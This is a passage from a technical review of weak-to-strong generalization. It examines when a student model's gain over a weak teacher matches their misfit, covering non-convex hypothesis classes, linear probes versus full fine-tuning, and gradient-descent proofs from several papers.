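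*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious, noting that earlier results on language models do not always show linear behaviour. It argues that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights can enforce this behaviour. The penalty makes *V* more nearly convex, but the earlier argument about penalties still applies. In the linearised model, the penalised student is the best fit within a certain distance of the pretrained weights, and Theorem 1 covers only targets within that distance.

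A stable kernel is also not enough for Theorem 1, because it only shows that the network behaves almost linearly on the path from the pretrained weights to the student. The proof needs the points between the student and the *target* to be in the class, and training on weak labels may never go near the target.

### Experiments with and without a convex class

Charikar and colleagues used linear heads in nearly all their experiments. Their synthetic experiments used squared loss but had the same design as the later tests of averaged heads, with a two-layer teacher, an eight-layer student and 100 new tasks.

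The gain also closely matched the misfit when the student had the representation that defined the tasks, and when both models had noisy versions of that representation, with five times as much noise for the weak model. The deeper network was not always the stronger one. When pretraining was cut to 5 tasks with 250 examples each, the eight-layer network learned worse features than the two-layer one, and its students did worse than their teachers by about the misfit.

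They also trained linear heads on real data. To predict three molecular properties, they used a 12-layer transformer pretrained on molecules as the strong model and two-layer transformers with much less pretraining as the teachers. The other tasks were scoring essays by English learners on six criteria and rating French reviews of public services. In the plots for all these tasks, the gain broadly follows the misfit.

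On the molecular data, the gain matches the misfit only roughly. The tables list the weak error minus the misfit alongside the student's true error, and the difference between the two is how far the gain falls short of the misfit. There is a shortfall for every teacher on all three datasets, ranging from 0.04 to 0.17 on Lipop, 1.1 to 3.4 on ESOL, and 0.09 to 6.5 on FreeSolv. On ESOL, it is often larger than the student's entire error. These classes were convex, so the cause must be something else, such as a target outside *V* or a small sample. A similar shortfall in a fully fine-tuned network would therefore not be enough to show that non-convexity caused it.

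In the non-convex test described earlier, Charikar and colleagues added tanh, ReLU or sigmoid after the linear head, and the gain still followed the misfit. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. It comes from one synthetic setting, all the synthetic runs used the same random seed, and the results appear only as plots, with no number for how far the gain departs from the misfit. The paper also doesn't report how large the inputs to the three functions were. If most fell where tanh or sigmoid is nearly flat, or on one side of the ReLU's kink, the test involved less curvature than the choice of functions suggests.

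### Why the gain can follow the misfit anyway

Non-convexity has only a small effect when the student ends up close to the target. Suppose the head is φ(a·z) and the target is φ((a + Δ)·z), where φ is a smooth function such as a sigmoid and *z* is the feature vector. The student's weight vector is *a*, and Δ is the difference between the target's weight vector and the student's.

1. At the end of training, a small change in *a* no longer changes the training loss to first order. This means that E[(w − s)·φ′(a·z)·z] = 0.
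2. A Taylor expansion around the student gives g − s = φ′(a·z)(Δ·z) + ½φ″(ξ)(Δ·z)², where ξ lies between a·z and (a + Δ)·z and depends on the input.
3. Multiply this by w − s and average over the inputs. The first term vanishes because of step 1, which leaves the cross term c = ½E[(w − s)·φ″(ξ)·(Δ·z)²].

Substituting this into gain = misfit − 2c gives

**gain = misfit − E[(w − s)·φ″(ξ)·(Δ·z)²]**

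For a linear head, φ″ is zero and the gain equals the misfit. For a curved head, the departure depends on the square of Δ, so halving the difference between the two heads cuts the departure to roughly a quarter. This formula does not apply directly to ReLU, which has a kink. But ReLU's departure comes only from inputs where one head outputs zero and the other does not. When the heads are close, there are few such inputs and the outputs on them are small, so the effect is usually second order too.

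In the earlier sigmoid example, the heads output σ(c) and σ(2c) for a slope *c*. If the teacher outputs (0.94, 0.685), the student with the lowest squared loss has slope 1 and a misfit of 0.0410, whatever the target is.

| Target's slope | Student error | Gain | Misfit minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0408 | 0.0002 |
| 1.2 | 0.0014 | 0.0402 | 0.0008 |
| 1.4 | 0.0044 | 0.0383 | 0.0027 |
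| 3 | 0.0313 | 0.0176 | 0.0234 |
| −1 | 0.3968 | −0.0116 | 0.0526 |

For the first three targets, a plot of gain against misfit would look like one for a convex class. But the gain is less than half the misfit for a target with slope 3, and it is negative for a target with slope −1.

If w − s had the opposite sign on both inputs, the gain would instead exceed the misfit by the amounts in the last column. Across many random tasks, the points would therefore scatter on both sides of the line. The gap between gain and misfit is also small whenever the student's disagreements with its teacher are unrelated to the curvature term, even if the student is not especially close to the target. Either this or a student close to the target could explain the results with tanh, ReLU and sigmoid. Plots of gain against misfit can't distinguish the two explanations, because they don't show the student's error.

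The same argument works when training changes every weight in a smooth network. Replace the network by its linear approximation at the student's weights, and let *e* be the root mean squared error of that approximation when it predicts the target. Then

gain ≥ misfit − 2e·√misfit

so the student improves on its teacher whenever *e* is less than half of √misfit. Unlike Theorem 1, this bound does not require the best fit in the whole class. A local minimum is enough, which is closer to what training a network actually achieves. The target still has to be a function that the network can compute.

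The bound also shows that a teacher is risky if the student can nearly reproduce it, because √misfit is then small and even a small *e* can turn the gain into a loss. The proof of the converse of Theorem 1 used this effect by moving the teacher towards the student.

### Linear probes and full fine-tuning

The original OpenAI experiments compared *linear probes*, which train only a new linear head on a frozen model, with students whose weights were all fine-tuned. Both kinds of student improved on their teachers in a similar pattern across model sizes, but full fine-tuning gave better results. When trained on correct labels, probes averaged 72% accuracy over a group of language tasks, and fully fine-tuned students averaged 82%.

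In a third variant, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model on weak labels and then trained a linear probe on its final-layer features with correct labels. The probe reached 78%, so fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to recover with a linear probe. The final layer's features had therefore changed, and an analysis that freezes them leaves out that effect. This result does not refute the linearised account, because the features in that account come from the gradients of every layer, not just the last layer's activations.

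Probes also did well on images. A probe on a ResNet-50 reached 60.7% accuracy on ImageNet when its teacher was AlexNet, which has 56.6% accuracy. The same probe reached 63.7% when trained on correct labels.

Another experiment shows that a well-behaved class guarantees little on its own. The researchers trained teachers on only some of the features available to the student, so the student's head could copy the teacher exactly. These students improved very little. When the researchers instead made weak labels of the same accuracy by randomly flipping some correct labels, the students became much more accurate than their labels. The teachers in the first case are members of *V*, or nearly so, since they were classifiers trained on yes-or-no labels. The random flips, however, are errors that no member of *V* can reproduce.

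Fully fine-tuned students beat their teachers in almost all of the OpenAI settings, so a non-convex class doesn't prevent improvement. But those experiments measured accuracy and agreement, while the misfit-gain inequality is about loss. Xu, Yao and colleagues also fully fine-tuned students, but did not compare gain with misfit. No plot of gain against misfit for fully fine-tuned students seems to have been published in 2026 or earlier. A useful plot would measure both in the same loss and repeat the comparison against the best strong model trained on correct labels, so that the effect of a target outside *V* would not be mistaken for an effect of non-convexity.

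### Proofs that follow the training instead

Other proofs analyse gradient descent step by step instead of using the projection argument. They can handle a non-convex class, but only for a specific kind of data and network.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a binary classification task in which each input has three patches in random order. One patch is noise and the other two carry signals about the label. An *easy* signal always points in the same direction for a given label. A *hard* signal can appear with either sign, so a linear model can't use it. Some inputs have only easy signals, some have only hard ones, and some have one of each.

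The teacher applies one linear filter to every patch and adds up the results. It cannot do better than guessing on inputs with only hard signals, so if these make up a fraction *p* of the data, its error rate is at least p/2. The student is a two-layer ReLU network that can represent a perfect classifier. Its class is not generally convex, because averaging two such networks can require twice as many filters. The student improves because the teacher uses easy signals to correctly label inputs that contain both kinds, and the student learns the hard signals from those labels.

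The theorems assume that the inputs have many more dimensions than there are training examples, that easy signals are easier to learn than hard ones, and that mixed inputs are much more common than inputs with only hard signals. There are two cases:

- With relatively few weak labels, the student ends up fitting all of them, including the wrong ones. Above a certain number of labels, its error on new inputs is nevertheless close to zero. Below a similar number, its error is at least 0.12p.
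- With many weak labels, the student passes through a stage at which it predicts the true label on every training input, even where the teacher's label was wrong. Stopping there gives an error close to zero on new inputs.

The lower bound of 0.12p is less than the teacher's error of about p/2, so it does not rule out some improvement. But in a simulation with 75 weak labels, the student stayed close to its teacher's accuracy of 85%. With 2,000 labels, it did better than the teacher. With 20,000, it became almost perfect and then got worse as training continued. Oh and colleagues do not prove this late decline.

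They also tested a modified version of the MNIST digit images, with some digits dimmed to act as hard signals. The student's average accuracy was 1.4 points below the teacher's with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points above with 1,000, and 0.7 points above with 2,500. Its accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so the rise and fall in the gap is only suggestive.

A student with almost no error disagrees with its teacher almost exactly where the teacher is wrong, so its disagreement rate nearly equals its gain in accuracy, as in the convex theory. Here, however, the near-equality follows from the student's accuracy, and the theorems don't establish it for students that are only partly right. In the first case, the successful student has almost no misfit on the labels it was trained on, so misfit has to be measured on new inputs.

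*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a result about reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. The true reward is a sum of several tasks, each of which depends on the input through a single direction. The student is a two-layer network with a group of neurons for each task. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a *q*-dimensional subspace. The teacher is a small network that has nearly learned the direction for one task.

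The student in this model trains on a nonlinear transformation of the teacher's scores instead of minimising its misfit. The inputs it draws come mostly from the subspace for the relevant task. Under these assumptions, and if the reward for the task is an even function, a constant fraction of the neurons for that task line up with the right direction after about q^(3/2) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The neurons for the other tasks keep what they had learned if those tasks have enough neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct scores for the one task, with inputs drawn from all directions, can overwrite the neurons of similar tasks.

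In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and q = 128, the neurons for the target task reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning had not finished learning the task after 20 million steps.

Awano and Suzuki count this as surpassing the teacher because the student learns the teacher's task while keeping abilities the teacher never had. This is a weaker result than a positive gain. The theorem covers only the directions of the first-layer weights and omits the second layer, so it does not bound the student's error. The accuracy it guarantees for those directions is also no better than the teacher's, up to logarithmic factors.
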